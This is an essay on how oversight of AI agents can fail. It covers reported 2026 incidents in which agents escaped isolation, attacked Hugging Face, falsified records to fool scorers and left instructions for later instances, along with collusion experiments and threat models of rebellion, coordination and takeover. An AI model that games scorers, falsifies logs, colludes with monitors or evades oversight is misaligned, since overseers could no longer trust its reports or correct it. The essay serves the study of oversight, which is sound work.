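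A monitor that checks actions one at a time can miss what they do together. OpenAI paused its internal use of a long-running model after several incidents, then rebuilt its safeguards to examine whole sequences of actions and what they were leading to. Only a monitor that examines sequences would connect the purchasing agent's two $15,000 orders.

### What a silent monitor does to the rest of the chain

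Suppose the agent does something seriously wrong in 2% of weeks, and a working monitor reports 90% of those weeks. After a week without an alarm, the chance that something went seriously wrong is about 0.2%. If the monitor has failed, the chance is still 2%, but the manager can't distinguish this from a week in which a working monitor raised no alarm.

The mistake then reaches the auditor, who may use the monitor's log to decide which orders to examine, and the regulator, who reads the auditor's report. All three people could be honest, competent and impossible to blackmail, and still do nothing. The legal deadlines for reporting an incident wouldn't start either.

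False alarms can do similar damage. Suppose the agent takes 5,000 actions a week, five of them are seriously wrong, and the monitor flags 90% of the bad actions and 1% of the harmless ones. The monitor will raise about 54 alarms, and a manager with time to investigate 50 of them will find about four of the five bad actions. If the monitor still flags 90% of the bad actions but also flags 5% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 254 alarms, and the same manager will find fewer than one bad action a week on average.

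An organisation can check whether a monitor that raises no alarms is still working by planting harmless test cases. A monitor that catches 90% of problems would miss three in a row only one time in a thousand, so planting three test cases a week would soon reveal one that had stopped working. This works less well if the monitor is an AI that can recognise the test cases, since AI models often behave better when they suspect a test.

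### When AI helps to build the monitor

AI systems increasingly write the software that people use to monitor AI systems. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems were writing over 80% of the code Anthropic approved by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. OpenAI uses agents to train, evaluate and secure its future models.

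*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a scenario in which a model already in use at the company weakens the company's safety systems, and a later, more capable model causes harm through the gap. The first model might create the gap deliberately, or staff might come to rely on AI so much that they stop noticing gaps. Evidence that a model can't cause severe harm by itself is therefore incomplete. The reviewers also couldn't tell what checks would apply to the model in question, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by one research group or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 people.

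Having an AI build its own monitor is circular, because people use the monitor to decide whether to trust the AI, but have to trust the AI to have built the monitor properly. Suppose a new monitor has a 10% chance of having a serious gap, and tests miss 10% of such gaps. If the two failures are independent, the chance that a gap gets through is 1%. But if the same AI wrote the monitor and the tests, and the tests overlook whatever the monitor overlooks, the chance is 10%.

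So far there is better evidence of people relying carelessly on AI for monitoring than of AI sabotaging it. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by searching its own records after OpenAI's announcement (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). To search about 141,000 transcripts quickly, it used AI agents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the agents missed a set of transcripts. Staff discovered this in August while preparing files for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the missing set contained a fourth incident that was by then seven months old.

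Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is only partly reassuring, because Claude was checking Claude's conduct. People couldn't realistically have done the review instead, since at one minute per transcript it would have taken one full-time reader about 77 years.

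Anthropic could give part of the work to another company's model, which may have different blind spots. It could also have people check a random sample, including transcripts that the AI considered harmless. These people must be able to recognise a problem, and Chan and colleagues worry that staff will lose this expertise as they do less of the research themselves. They consider the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem. The false labels that Claude Mythos Preview gave when judging other AIs' refusals suggest the same.

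### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

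OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, and it used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. But it wasn't running them on these tests, so the agents didn't attack or bypass them. Ordinary security tools were running and raised alarms several times, as OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
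| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Leaders who handle the July 5 alarm don't know how significant the message board is |
| June 27 | A security tool flags unusual network activity, and staff trace it to a hacking test | On-call staff advise that the test doesn't need to stop |
| July 5 | An alarm follows the failure of an internal service that agents have overloaded | Staff take the service offline, add protections and resume testing on July 7 |
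| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data |
| July 19 | A security tool flags unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Staff stop the tests and connect them to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, so OpenAI had three warnings before the attack and none during it. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its own security team had discovered the activity. The team did raise an alarm on July 19, but it concerned OpenAI's own systems and came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. Hugging Face's staff and its own agents had already stopped the attack on their side.

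OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitors may perform worse in the next incident, because OpenAI had used hindsight from this one to get better at spotting such behavior. An earlier alarm also might not have been enough. On June 27, the right people received the alarm and correctly identified its cause, but let the test continue.

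OpenAI has since changed what triggers an alarm and how staff must respond. It now requires reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alarms, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, someone had to make the case for stopping. The new rule will interrupt some harmless work, but agents will no longer keep running because a reviewer is slow or unsure.

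### Agents that tampered with their own records

The agents didn't attack the reasoning monitors, but many of them tried to fool the *scorer*, the program that marks the hacking test. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, and they had quickly found a way to produce the right answers by cheating. They believed the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to falsify that record. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't built the check that worried them, so the effort couldn't have improved their scores.

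METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed clear interest in tampering with records, or about half by a looser count. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. Every false entry the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they point out that more careful falsification would have been harder to notice.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the final logs its scorers or monitors receive. This seems to conflict with METR's finding of false entries in the transcripts OpenAI supplied. The two organizations may be describing different things, since METR saw no agent succeed in rewriting the original record afterward. Both say that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and rarely tried to deceive people.

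An agent that falsifies a record to get a better score could also mislead its overseers without meaning to, because staff, monitors and investigators may all rely on that record. For example, the purchasing agent could alter the delivery log to improve its performance score, and an auditor who later read the log would get the same false information as the scoring program.

The investigators also had to rely on AI to examine AI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days at OpenAI's offices, so they used what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents" for much of the reading. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two involved in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the findings, attributes only about 5% of the activity to it. The automated search missed several cases of tampering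 that the investigators knew about, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so the true share is probably above 7%.

METR also depended on OpenAI for access, which gave it a reason to avoid offending the company. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, and the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. METR took no payment, but it used free computing credits worth roughly $400,000. It says that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and OpenAI gave it unusually good access.

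### How other incidents came to light

OpenAI's next disclosure came after researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported in early September that its agents had left about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. The researchers had pieced together deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't made the episode public and promised rules for disclosing such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

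It published those rules on September 16 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six cases it had observed during training or testing in the previous six months. Tech Times UK's *AI Model Claims It Doesn't Answer to Humans and Must Be 'Freed'* (2026) describes models that hid errors, made up information, used an access key without permission and moved files out of their intended environment. A model that hides an error deprives a monitor, and everyone above it, of accurate information, though none of these actions was a direct attack on a monitor.

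The case nearest to rebellion involved an unreleased research model that had to summarise its work so that it could continue after its context filled up. It put unrelated instructions into 27 of these summaries. One contained the line "You do not answer to corporations or governments", addressed to the next instance. The model was therefore interfering with its own later restraint, not with a monitoring program. OpenAI warns that the six cases don't show how common such behaviour is.

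Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of behavior on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind an access restriction or a fee, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Getting around the tool's limits bypassed a restriction on the agent incidentally during a task, but none of the four behaviors was an attack on a monitor. Anthropic found the cases in its own tests and internal use, and considers their impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

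In these cases, usually either no monitor was watching or nobody acted on what people or security tools had noticed. The same was true of the UK institute's incident in July, which general network monitoring caught. But people can only disclose incidents they know about. An agent that completely silenced its monitor would be the least likely to appear in such a report, so the absence of disclosed cases is weak evidence that none has happened.

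### Did the agents only do what people asked?

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the summer's incidents have a fairly ordinary explanation. AI systems have long found shortcuts that satisfy the letter of a goal but defeat its purpose. In these cases, developers built agents to find weaknesses in software, told them to do so, and put them in flawed or permissive environments. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Stokel-Walker in August. She is more worried about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm.

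Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming by AI systems, pointed out in the same article that the agents kept choosing routes their operators hadn't authorised. He considers it significant that this happened at several developers. Those companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent it and still haven't, which suggests that the problem is hard to fix. He thinks the science is too immature to tell whether it is inevitable.

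Several findings in OpenAI's technical report, which came out later that month, support Mitchell because they result from human choices. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Training had rewarded some earlier cheating because OpenAI hadn't caught it. When OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software that customers normally get, their tendency to break into infrastructure during the test fell by a factor of more than 100.

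But agents have also tried to hack systems without being asked to. The same report describes an agent that, during training on May 8, had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents it couldn't open. It tried to break into an internal service to reach them, and failed. In another training task, an agent took control of its machine because it had to set a post on a practice website to a particular time. Anthropic's October cases also include some from ordinary internal use.

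The agents that attacked Hugging Face also understood their task. METR found that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment, but thought it would help the group. A few refused and left, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in.

Hobbhahn's description therefore fits the later evidence better, although the developers may train their models in similar ways, which would make the recurrence weaker evidence. Mitchell's point about responsibility still holds, since people set the impossible tasks, removed the safeguards and dismissed the alarm. The spreadsheet is the most useful example for deciding where to put monitors. A company that monitored only its hacking tests would have missed it, and a hospital can't assume that a routine task such as buying gloves needs no monitoring.

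## Whether a rebellion needs one dominant intelligence

An AI purchasing agent could escape correction for years by getting around one manager, one auditor and one monitor. Many of the people who first worried about AI rebellion expected a single AI to end up ruling everyone. An AI that only needs to avoid correction can skip most of the steps in their argument.

### From an intelligence explosion to a singleton

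The argument begins with Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one. A machine needs a reason to do this, and the usual one is that self-improvement is an instrumental goal, meaning that it helps the machine achieve its other goals.

The improvements must then come quickly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expresses their speed as a fraction:

rate of improvement = effort spent on improvement ÷ difficulty of improvement.

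Once the AI does most of the AI research itself, the research effort grows with its intelligence. If the research stays equally difficult, intelligence grows exponentially, which is Good's explosion. If the difficulty rises as fast as the intelligence, it offsets the added effort and progress is steady. The argument therefore depends on how quickly AI research gets harder, which is an empirical question.

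The speed of AI progress matters because the leading AI will have rivals. A six-month lead would make it about 19% more capable than its nearest rival if capabilities double every two years, but 64 times as capable if they double every month. Bostrom calls a lead a *decisive strategic advantage* if it is large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination.

The AI would still have to turn its intelligence into power. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky summarises the "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom thinks would let it do this. They include hacking software across the world, manipulating people, making money very quickly, and developing weapons that could overpower armies.

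Finally, the AI has to use its advantage. Bostrom points out that the United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 and did not take over the world. He thinks an AI might be less restrained, partly because it wouldn't have to keep a government and a public on its side. If it went ahead, it would become a singleton. (A democratic world government would also count as a singleton, so the word doesn't always refer to an AI.)

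An agent can get around an overseer without improving itself, outpacing its rivals or being able to defeat an army. It needs a reason to avoid correction, some way of affecting the people or programs that could correct it, and enough skill to succeed. The models that blackmailed a fictional executive in 2025 had no decisive advantage over anyone, and neither did the agent that invented several people to pressure a software maintainer in July 2026. These cases show that AI systems try such methods long before they could dominate anyone, but not that the methods work, since the executive was fictional and the maintainer refused.

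### Rebellion by many AIs

If one dominant AI isn't necessary, several other kinds of failure are possible. They differ mainly in how much the AI systems have to coordinate.

| Scenario | AI systems involved | Coordination needed | Do the systems resist their overseers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One dominant AI | One | None | Yes |
| Copies of one model | Thousands to hundreds of millions | A shared plan | Yes |
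| Coalition of different systems | A few or many | A bargain between systems with different aims | Yes |
| Unconnected agents | Many | None | Yes, but each resists only its own |
| Gradual disempowerment | Many | None | No |

Karnofsky argues that the threat could come from many copies of an AI. Developing an AI system costs far more than running it, so a developer that has just trained one can afford to run many copies. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and run more copies.

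No copy has to be smarter than a skilled person in this scenario. But people could still switch off the servers, so Karnofsky expects the copies to look for a safe "headquarters". They might use deception, threats or promises to get people to rent servers in their own names. Or they might stay on a company's servers and pretend to be earning the company money. Even a rebellion on this scale would therefore probably begin by getting around a few overseers.

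One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI systems, which will keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that this won't help if the AIs side with each other against people. That seems right, but Karnofsky's essay starts by assuming this coordination and leaves the reasons for it to later essays. The argument therefore assumes that a very large number of AIs will cooperate, instead of assuming a superintelligence. If they cooperated perfectly, they would also be hard to distinguish from one dominant AI.

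A coalition of different systems would find the same cooperation harder to achieve. Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent favours suppliers who reply quickly, and its monitor, from another developer, tries to avoid raising false alarms. Both might gain if the monitor didn't report the agent. A third system, such as the one that pays the bills, would give the coalition more access, but it would also have its own aims to satisfy and might report the other two.

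### Agents that never meet

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a two-part catastrophe that requires no dominant AI and, at first, no agreement between AIs.

In the first part, machine learning makes society much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure, while goals that are hard to measure fall behind. Reported crime is easier to reduce than actual crime, for example, so a police force that uses AI to improve its figures may end up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Companies that use AI to raise profits may similarly manipulate customers and capture regulators. People would fix many of these problems at first, but the systems would eventually become too complicated to understand, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

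In the second part, some AI systems seek influence for themselves. Developers keep systems that perform well in training, and a system that wants influence has a reason to perform well. Choosing systems that seem trustworthy doesn't solve this, because seeming trustworthy then becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano calls attempts to find and remove such systems "immune systems", and the hospital's monitor is a small example. They work only if they understand something that the influence-seeking system doesn't. As AI becomes more sophisticated than people, the immune systems will have to be AI too, and they may start seeking influence themselves.

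These systems might behave well for years because good behavior gets them more work. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack could cause a few of them to fail, which would make the disturbance worse and cause others to fail. At some point people could no longer recover, and the remaining systems would have little reason to keep cooperating. Christiano calls this a "correlated automation failure". The systems could all turn against people at about the same time without communicating, because they would be responding to the same opportunity.

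Christiano also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries it out. Their attempts to regain control might fail for the same reason.

One reader objected that an economy run by many AIs might come to be run by one. AI systems may be able to merge more easily than human organisations, so a country that let its AI-run companies merge could end up with a single AI controlling its economy. Christiano replied that this would make the danger worse but wouldn't change the basic situation. But mergers could also produce a dominant AI in a world with many, without an intelligence explosion.

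### Drexler's many services

K. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* questions whether very capable AI has to be an agent with aims of its own. Companies develop AI for particular jobs, such as translating a document or designing a part, and each job has limits on time and resources. A large collection of such services could do everything a superintelligence could, without any one service having a long-term plan for the world.

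Drexler applies the same idea to the intelligence explosion. AI research also consists of many separate jobs, and as AI services take over more of them, research could speed up enormously without any AI redesigning itself. People could also use several services that don't share information to check each other's work.

This is a good reason to doubt that progress must lead to a singleton, but developers haven't kept to narrow services. The purchasing agent reads mail, negotiates and spends money for months at a time, because a hospital gets more from such an agent than from a program that only compares prices. Even a collection of narrow services could contain one that weakens its own monitor. If services do nearly all the work, people may lose influence even if no service resists them.

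### Losing influence without a revolt

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of society even if no AI sought power. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to do the work. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' wages has a reason to keep those citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If its taxes came mainly from AI companies, it would have much less reason to do so.

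They give the most detail about the economy. In the United States, consumers account for around 70% of spending and, by their measure, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Most people can buy things because someone pays them to work. If AI did the work instead, most of the money would go elsewhere, and companies would gradually respond less to what ordinary people wanted.

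Companies that insisted on close human supervision would be slower and more expensive than their competitors, so they would either drop the supervision or lose business. Schools and employers would invest less in training people for jobs they expected AI to take, which would leave people less able to compete. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence the laws that might have slowed the change. People might remain fairly rich and lose only their say in what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

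No AI acts against its overseers in this scenario, so it isn't a rebellion. The off switch still works, but a hospital that has dismissed its purchasing staff would run out of gloves if it turned the AI off. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long pause, or a law that kept people in certain jobs, would give societies time to respond.

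Gradual disempowerment and rebellion could still reinforce each other. A manager who can't do without the agent is easier to bribe or deceive, and an agent that has escaped correction can make the hospital even more dependent on it.

### Would an AI build its own successor?

The argument for a dominant AI assumes that an AI able to improve itself would do so. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that it might refuse because a more capable AI might have different aims and push its creator aside, which is also why people fear superintelligence.

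Salib's example is an AI that developers trained to make paper clips, which it always did by bending metal. It learned to value bending metal, because that had earned it rewards. If it trained a more capable successor with the same rewards, the successor might discover that casting paper clips in moulds is faster, and learn to value casting. The developers would be delighted, but the first AI would regard the successor as a disaster because it didn't value bending metal.

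Something similar happened in a simple experiment that Salib describes. Researchers trained an AI in a game where it needed keys to open chests, and keys were scarce. The AI learned to value keys as well as chests. When the researchers moved it to a game with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

Salib thinks even exact copies, which seem safer for the AI, could have conflicting goals. Developers usually reward an AI for what it does itself, so it may learn to care about its own results rather than results in general. Two copies of the purchasing agent, working for different hospitals, might then compete for the last box of gloves. This is also an objection to Karnofsky's scenario, in which the copies all work together.

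Salib argues that whether an AI holds back depends on which of three abilities it gains first: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, or making sure that a successor shares its aims. Recognising the danger seems easiest, because most people can follow the argument, while only a few can advance AI research and nobody has worked out how to align a successor. An AI will therefore most likely see the danger before it can improve itself, and then wait until it can do so safely. Salib predicts that progress will level off for a time around human ability as a result, "at least if AIs have their way".

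So far, AI systems have shown little reluctance to build their successors. They already write most of Anthropic's code, and they generally help with this work when people ask. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen without any AI wanting one. This is consistent with Salib's argument, which is about an AI that decides for itself, and Salib also warns that people might build a superintelligence anyway.

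Salib's argument may even strengthen the case that an AI could rebel on a small scale. An AI that feared its successor would have a reason to stop people from building it. Salib suggests that such an AI could spoil researchers' data, put bugs in their code or produce misleading results. It would then be deceiving its overseers or interfering with their work, even though it had chosen not to become more powerful.

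### Would a revolt pay?

In an essay excerpted in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Panickssery, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI systems would gain much from a revolt. In the mildest revolt he considers, AIs take ownership of themselves and leave everything else alone. Because more AIs are so easy to make, competition would keep their wages close to the cost of running them. If an AI earned $1.00 an hour and its computers cost 98 cents an hour, owning itself would be worth 2 cents an hour.

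That is a good argument against revolt by an AI that wants wages, but the purchasing agent isn't trying to keep its earnings. It would lose its present aims if the manager retrained it, and how much it values those aims doesn't depend on the market price of its work. Rebels could also seize land, factories and computers, which would be worth much more than self-ownership.

Hanson puts the probability of an intelligence explosion that ends in disaster at much less than 1%. Such an explosion would require a technique that brings a sudden leap, works for a very wide range of tasks, and stays secret within one project, and each of these traits is rare. The AI would also have to become an agent and radically change its aims without its owners noticing, even though they test it heavily.

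Multiplying the probabilities of rare events can be misleading when the events are related. If a sudden leap, a broad technique and long secrecy each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.1%. A reader, Vasco Grilo, replied that an AI able to improve itself would probably produce both a sudden leap and a broad technique. If those two always came together, the chance of all three would be 1%.

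The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that Hanson treats AIs as either obedient tools or independent beings with their own interests. Miller worries more about systems in between, which he compares to a film villain's henchmen: strong, fast and able to act without supervision, but bad at following instructions. In his example, a government tells an AI to weaken an enemy during a crisis, and the AI follows the order literally and causes millions of deaths. This requires no intelligence explosion or wish to rule. It would be misalignment rather than rebellion, but the incidents of summer 2026 look more like Miller's henchmen than Hanson's tools.

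### How AIs could trust each other

Any conspiracy among AIs needs trust. Suppose the purchasing agent offers the hospital's monitor something in return for its silence. If the monitor stays silent, it gains 4 if the offer is genuine and the agent keeps its word, and loses 6 if the agent betrays it or the offer is a test by the hospital. Reporting the offer is worth 0. If *q* is the probability that the offer is genuine and the agent keeps its word, silence is worth 4*q* - 6(1 - *q*), which is positive only when *q* is above 0.6. The hospital could therefore keep the monitor honest by making at least half of all such offers tests. But false offers would also make genuine offers from people harder for AIs to believe.

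AIs might be able to trust one another more easily than people do. Salib suggests that they could show each other their code, and that an AI could predict what an exact copy would do by considering what it would do itself. There may also be only a few AIs at first, and small groups cooperate more easily.

Most of these methods would help overseers too. If one AI can confirm another's intentions by reading its code, the developer could probably do the same, and would have better access. If AIs make plans by email, an overseer can read the emails or pretend to be another AI. AIs that belong to competing companies would also have trouble showing each other their code, because each company would keep its code secret. Overseers can't fully rely on these advantages, since AIs might come to understand each other better than people understand them. But anyone who describes a scenario in which AIs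 can easily trust each other and people can't check them needs to explain why.

The strongest reply is that the AIs could be copies of one model, with the same weights. Suppose 500 agents are planning something, and each has a 1% chance of reporting the others. The chance that at least one reports is 1 - 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, if they decide independently, but only 1% if they are copies that always decide alike.

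Real copies are somewhere in between. Most of the OpenAI agents already active on the shared message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, but a few refused. The agents' messages also left a record that investigators could read. Because copies share the same weights, a test that exposes one may expose them all, and a developer can retrain the model once and replace every copy.

### Experiments on collusion

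Several recent experiments test whether AI agents cooperate against other people's interests, and they suggest that such cooperation doesn't require a conspiracy. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents an unfair advantage in two four-player games. One is a bluffing card game in which players can challenge each other's claims. In the other, players pick apples and must keep a river clean so that more grow.

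The offer was either a private channel for messages or secret advice on strategy, and it described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted had to choose a partner, who could also refuse. Refusing carried no penalty. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer.

Those refusals depended on the wording. When the offer no longer called the tool unfair, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the secret advice 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the advice 90% of the time. Both models accepted harmless tools at most 37% of the time, so neutral wording alone doesn't explain these results. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutral offer after refusing the one that called the tool unfair.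 An AI trying to recruit the hospital's monitor would presumably choose the neutral wording.

One honest partner could still prevent collusion. GPT-4.1 accepted the secret advice every time, but it chose Claude as its partner in 97% of cases and Claude always refused, so only 3% of the offers led to an alliance. Warnings also helped. When the offer raised ethical concerns, the larger models accepted it at most 16% of the time, except that Mixtral accepted it in about half of cases when the warning also mentioned penalties.

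Zeng and Rudzicz then watched four small models play. In the bluffing game, partners challenged other players' claims 31% of the time with the private channel, down from 98% without it, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32. They promised not to challenge each other in about three-quarters of their messages. A monitor that agreed not to question the purchasing agent would be doing much the same thing. But players expect some trickery in games, and the four models are far weaker than current ones.

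Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied what happens after agents begin to collude. Two agents each checked a piece of code and then had to accept or reject the other's work. A rule allowed them to accept only after reading the other's complete log, but the messages they could exchange were too short to contain one. They earned points for correct verdicts, so accepting usually earned them points. Cahyono counted an episode as collusion if both accepted anyway.

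The experiment changed the circumstances of 15 pairs of agents from each of three models. Every pair had already colluded twice. The table shows how often both agents kept accepting.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, rewards continue | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
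| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs of agents that were never rewarded did not collude, so rewards started the collusion and memory kept it going. Replacing one agent with a fresh copy ended the collusion only if the rewards had stopped. Even then, the remaining agent accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts. When the rewards continued, collusion often began again, including in 69 of 90 runs where the replacement was a different model.

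These agents had a rule they couldn't follow and found a reasonable way to keep working. They weren't plotting against anyone. When Cahyono let them send complete logs, they went back to checking properly and accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. Because the study included only pairs that had already colluded, it may overstate how persistent collusion is. Still, a hospital that finds its monitor has been approving the agent's orders without checking them shouldn't expect a new incentive alone to fix the problem. It should also clear both systems' memories and find out whether the monitor had a rule it couldn't follow.

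AIs can also collude without exchanging messages. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), two AI sellers set prices for 300 rounds and saw the results. Full competition would bring each seller a profit of 22.30, and monopoly pricing would bring 33.75. The sellers earned 27.36, so they obtained 44% of the possible extra profit, which is how the researchers measured collusion.

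When the researchers told the sellers that someone would monitor their behavior, the share fell to 28%, but both figures are uncertain enough that the drop may be chance. Telling them that someone would monitor their thoughts made almost no difference. This was a small model, and nobody punished it for colluding. When told to avoid collusion, it set even higher prices and earned less, which looks more like confusion than defiance. The larger GPT-5.4 followed such instructions better.

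The researchers also adjusted the model's internal activity to make it compete or collude, and the sellers' share of the extra profit ranged from about 1% to 78%. Another model read the sellers' reasoning and estimated the chance that they were colluding, but its average estimate stayed between 32% and 34%. An agent might therefore collude without leaving any sign of it in the reasoning that a monitor reads, although here the researchers caused the collusion.

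### When nobody takes responsibility

A group of AIs can also fail at safety when every member is trying to cooperate with people. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500.

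The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people, which brought the average to at least $1,445. The agents had to choose between missing patients and overspending.

Teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent did. The share was about 59 percentage points lower with Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 points lower with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 points lower with Opus 4.1 and 1 point lower with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model behaves on its own is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

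Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it harmed patients, and to fix it if they did notice. Accounting for these three behaviors reduced the average advantage of a single agent from 24 points to 4. In the news task, though, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

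Asking agents to review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to give one agent responsibility for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. All the agents were Claude models, so teams of other developers' models might behave differently.

An outside observer may not be able to tell whether a team of AIs is ignoring a danger or hiding it. A hospital that suspected a conspiracy might split up its AIs and limit their contact, which could leave each of them even less responsible for the whole. The result also complicates Drexler's proposal for narrow AI services. They are less likely to form long-term plans, but a service that does only its own job may not report a problem elsewhere.

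### Whether local successes add up

These experiments make it more plausible that AIs could weaken oversight without a leader, but weakening it in many places wouldn't by itself give them control of society. Suppose 10,000 hospitals use purchasing agents, and each agent has a 1% chance of gaining a lasting hold over its manager in a given year. About 100 would succeed that year, and their hospitals would buy worse supplies, but the agents wouldn't control the police, the courts or the power stations. They might not even share a goal, since an agent that favours one supplier gains nothing when another hospital buys from that supplier's competitor.

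The agents' successes would matter more if they were connected. If all 10,000 agents ran on one model and reacted the same way to a software update, there might instead be a 1% chance that all of them succeeded at once. The average number of successes would still be 100, but the worst case would be far worse. Similar agents might also run power grids, payments and hospitals in the same country. Even then, the agents would have to keep those systems running without people's help, or persuade people to keep helping.

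The most valuable overseers for an AI to influence are probably the staff of its own developer, because they decide how to train the next model and who will monitor it. An AI that hid its aims from them might be able to pass those aims to its successor, much as the plotters in an AI-enabled coup might build a secret loyalty into a model. It would first have to solve Salib's problem of making a more capable AI share its aims, which people can't yet do reliably. But it could try several times if nobody noticed the failures.

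An AI in that position might eventually become dominant even though it started out far from it. Hanson thinks a powerful AI is unlikely to change unnoticed because its owners would test it heavily. That is reasonable if the tests work and the people who read the results act on them. If an AI had already corrupted the tests or the people, its owners might see no warning before it gained a decisive advantage.
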